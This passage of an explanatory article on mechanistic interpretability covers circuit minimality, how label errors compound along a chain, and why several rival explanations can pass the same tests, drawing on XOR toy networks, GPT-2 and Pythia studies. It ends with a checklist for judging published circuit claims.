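| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

The output is always $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also gives $x_2$, and removing any one component breaks it. However, the circuit is not minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which gives the right answer alone. Many search methods test components one at a time and would miss this. Hadad and colleagues prove that a simple search avoids the problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which their certified tests have this property.

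*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead gives a provable guarantee that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. It repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the dataset and leaves components undecided if their status is unstable. This protects against an accidental choice of examples, but a stable circuit can still have the wrong labels.

### How label errors add up along a chain

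Even if a circuit is right, a description of it may name several steps in a row, and all of them have to be right for the whole account to be right. Suppose that each label is correct with probability $p$, and that whether one label is correct is independent of the others. The probability that all $n$ labels are correct is then

$$P = p^n$$

| Accuracy of each label | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
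|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

To be 90% sure of a five-step account, we would need each label to have about a 98% chance of being correct. Explainer-simulator scores can't be used as this probability, $p$, because they are correlations.

The induction results follow a similar pattern, although the measure is recovered loss. Under the usual account, scrubbing the queries, keys and values separately recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss, respectively. The product of these figures is 36%, close to the 35% recovered by scrubbing all three together. For the hypothesis that recovered 86%, the product of the separate figures is also 86%.

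It is a strong assumption that errors in labels are independent, especially if one language model wrote all the labels from the same kind of evidence. If five labels are each 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct can range from 50%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 90%, if all five are always wrong together.

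## Choosing among explanations that all pass the tests

The scores described so far apply to one explanation at a time, so two accounts that contradict each other could both score perfectly. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, under given assumptions, only one setting of its parameters fits the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense, meaning that only one account of a behaviour meets the criteria researchers use.

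A detailed account and a more abstract one can both be right, as with the pizza algorithm and the general algorithm that covers it. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two accounts as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, and either describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

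Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two directions.

The first search started from circuits. It listed every subgraph that could carry information from the inputs to the output, ran each one as a separate network, and kept the 85 that got every answer right. It then went through each circuit layer by layer. For every neuron, it listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. If no gate fitted a neuron, the search dropped that reading of the circuit. An average of 535.8 complete readings survived per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

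The second search started from algorithms. For this network, it tested two of the 56 XOR formulas that use AND, OR and negation and fit the network's depth. It tried every way of assigning each formula's intermediate gates to groups of neurons and measured the IIA of each assignment. Excluding assignments contained in a larger one, it found 159 with a perfect IIA, including some for each formula.

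One circuit can have two readings. As an invented example, suppose the first hidden layer has two active neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the later layers output $1 - |h_1 - h_2|/2$.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To treat a neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose which of its values count as on. If anything above 0 counts, $h_1$ means "at least one input is 1" and $h_2$ means "at least one input is 0", and the output is 1 when both are on. If only a value of 2 counts, $h_1$ means "both inputs are 1" and $h_2$ means "both inputs are 0", and the output is 1 when neither is on.

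Both readings are correct for every input, and we can't choose between them with a swap either. If we start with one input of each kind and set $h_1$ to 2, the first reading predicts that the output stays at 1 and the second predicts that it falls to 0, but the network outputs ½.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

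Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then did not change significantly. The drop is probably because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one.

A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects, and the toy results don't show which is stronger. XOR also has only four input combinations, so an explanation has very few cases to get right. Testing on thousands of varied prompts might rule out many more explanations.

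The toy networks prove that passing the tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 small for rival circuits. Their method gives every connection $e$ between components an adjustable score $l_e$. It trains these scores so that few connections remain and the model can still do the task with all the others set to zero. Once it has found a circuit $R$, it searches again with an extra penalty:

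$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$E$ is the set of all connections, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty grows with every connection the new circuit reuses.

On the name task, the method found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Overlap on the other benchmark tasks was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can contain several distinct mechanisms, each able to do the same task on its own.

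Some of the paper's results make it doubtful that the two circuits work independently inside the full model. The circuits share 64% of their heads and MLP layers, so they differ mainly in how those components connect. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain. If the second circuit worked independently, it should still have performed the task.

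Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times and found only 11 connections common to all the circuits. But the circuits used less than 3% of the model's connections on average, so 20 random choices of that size would almost certainly have had none in common. When they kept only those 11 connections, the resulting circuit still got more than 90% of prompts right.

They then reduced this core to three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit is right 86.7% of the time. The head's queries and keys receive nothing that distinguishes one position from another, so it should attend to all positions equally. This suggests that the circuit relies on how often each name occurs, since the head can't attend selectively to the repeated name.

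Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the logit of names it attends to. John occurs twice, so the head should lower John's logit more than Mary's. If this is right, the circuit counts names, whereas the earlier evidence suggested that the full model finds the position of the duplicate. A circuit can therefore give the right answers using a different algorithm from the model's main one.

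Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues found good circuits that used none of the three only after separating the prompts by the order of the names. Within each group, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could answer correctly without detecting the repetition.

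How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. With another search method, some circuits shared only 6% of their connections when they just had to favour the right name. The lowest overlap was 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so some of the variety comes from setting a target that is easy to meet.

Chen and colleagues also use a counting argument to prove that low-overlap circuits must exist under certain assumptions. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 connections out of 30. If a circuit's effect on each prompt can take 100 distinguishable values, three prompts allow only a million combinations, which means many circuits must have the same effects as another circuit. Four prompts allow 100 million combinations, and the argument no longer guarantees a match.

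The theorem assumes that the effects of connections roughly add up and that the resulting circuits stay close to the full model. It makes redundancy plausible in large networks but doesn't establish it for GPT-2 on a particular set of prompts.

### One description for many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* starts from a similar observation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It studies a copying task on sequences of unrelated words. Each input has five tokens, then a target token, then ten distractors, then the same five tokens again, and the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. With three samples per condition and five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

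In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different bands shared an average of 37% of their connections. Circuits from two samples of the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference between the bands' circuits came from repeating the search.

To see whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core that all the bands shared. They measured how much this raised accuracy on that band and on the others. To check whether their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six models used for this check, ablations had already shown that the two rules depended on different components.

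| | Copying words of different frequencies | Following two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between conditions | 37% to 76% | 21% |
| Share of the benefit that carried over | 81% to 97% | −6% |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This shared core also contained most of the heads with the typical induction pattern. One description, "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next", seems to fit all the circuits. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

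A third test swapped activations between bands, and IIA was at least 0.94 in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than the scores suggest. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already hold the answer, so they show that the models store the answer in the same form, but not that they reach it by the same steps. The copying task also has only one rule, so a single mechanism was likely from the start.

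Results on the name task are less reassuring. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make, such as the ablation and the score, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate and how many parts are involved, and 73% of pairs of statements differed. Early layers dominated in the most common statement and late layers in the next most common. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still differed.

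These statements describe where the computation happens but don't specify an algorithm. Finding a duplicate and suppressing it involves both early and late steps, so a circuit could support either statement depending on which steps it kept more of. However, Mahale also found that the circuits agreed in function barely more than expected by chance, which is harder to explain by a single mechanism.

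Redundancy also appears among individual neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three small models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Both subsets fit the description "these neurons push the model towards the intermediate answer", but "these 12 neurons are responsible" is too specific.

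A description of the steps a model takes can therefore be more stable than the circuit that carries them out. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason to align activations with the variables of a causal model instead of searching for circuits. But it acknowledges that a different, single mechanism might explain its results just as well as the combination of mechanisms it proposes.

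The opposite error is also possible. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that one circuit could combine the mechanisms for two tasks and still be about as faithful as a separate circuit for each. Giving that circuit a single label would hide the difference between the two mechanisms.

### Ways to choose

A pragmatist accepts any account that lets us predict and control the behaviour we care about, while a realist holds that at most one of two conflicting accounts is true, even if they are equally useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are based on different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

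The pragmatic answer works well for narrow purposes. Someone who only wants to disable the name task in GPT-2 can remove Chen and colleagues' first circuit without worrying about the second. Geiger and colleagues agree that for one precisely defined behaviour in one fixed system, this kind of control is about as much as one can ask for. But they point out that researchers are almost never in that position, because researchers see only a sample of what a model does, they may want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks have vague boundaries. For most purposes, the pragmatist also needs an account that holds for new inputs, which an unrestricted alignment map doesn't provide.

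Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, which for circuits usually means the one with the fewest connections. This is a poor guide. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node, and in their networks, sparsity did not narrow the choice to one explanation. In GPT-2, preferring fewer connections would favour the three-connection circuit, which fails on 13% of prompts and probably runs a different algorithm from the full model.

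Simplicity is more useful for comparing algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that causal abstraction either holds or fails, so it can't rank two imperfect accounts. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two items are equal, except for one unequal pair that it treats as equal. An exact account would build this exception into the algorithm. A simpler account is that the network checks for equality but misrepresents that pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler account may predict more, partly because people and neural networks both seem to learn solutions that compress well. That is a reason to test the simpler account first, but it doesn't show that a particular network learned it.

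Testing on new inputs can eliminate rival explanations if they predict different outputs for those inputs. A million more of the original name prompts, for example, wouldn't distinguish counting from finding the duplicate. Prompts that repeat both names could, but GPT-2's results on them fell between the two predictions. A mixture of both algorithms would fit those results, but that guess needs to be tested separately.

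Success on new inputs can also mean that a part is too general to explain much. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

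This case also shows that several results can amount to one piece of evidence when they depend on the same method. The large effect, the random control and the success on new questions all relied on setting neurons to zero, a value far from their usual ones. Replacing their activations with those from other questions was a different kind of test, and it changed the conclusion. Méloux and colleagues likewise recommend combining several criteria, following a framework by Vilas and others. They counted the explanations that passed separately for each of their two searches, so their totals don't show how many would meet the combined criteria.

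### Checks for a published claim

These checks start with what the claim says, because that determines which rivals matter:

1. Separate the steps from the parts. If a paper claims only that a model copies what followed an earlier occurrence, finding a second circuit that does the same is no objection. If it claims to have found *the* circuit, the second one refutes it.
2. Look for a named rival. The researchers should have written down at least one other algorithm and found an input or a swap for which the two predict different results.
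3. See whether they repeated the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three searches on fresh samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most of them find. Changing the ablation or the score as well would show how much depends on those choices.
4. Check what replaced the original activations. Random parts of the model are a useful comparison, but the researchers should also have tried activations from other inputs of the same kind.
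5. Look for predictions about new inputs, preferably ones the researchers made before running the test. If the claim is about particular content, such as Paris, the effect should weaken when that content changes.
6. If several accounts remain, use the simplest algorithm as a working hypothesis and keep the others on record.
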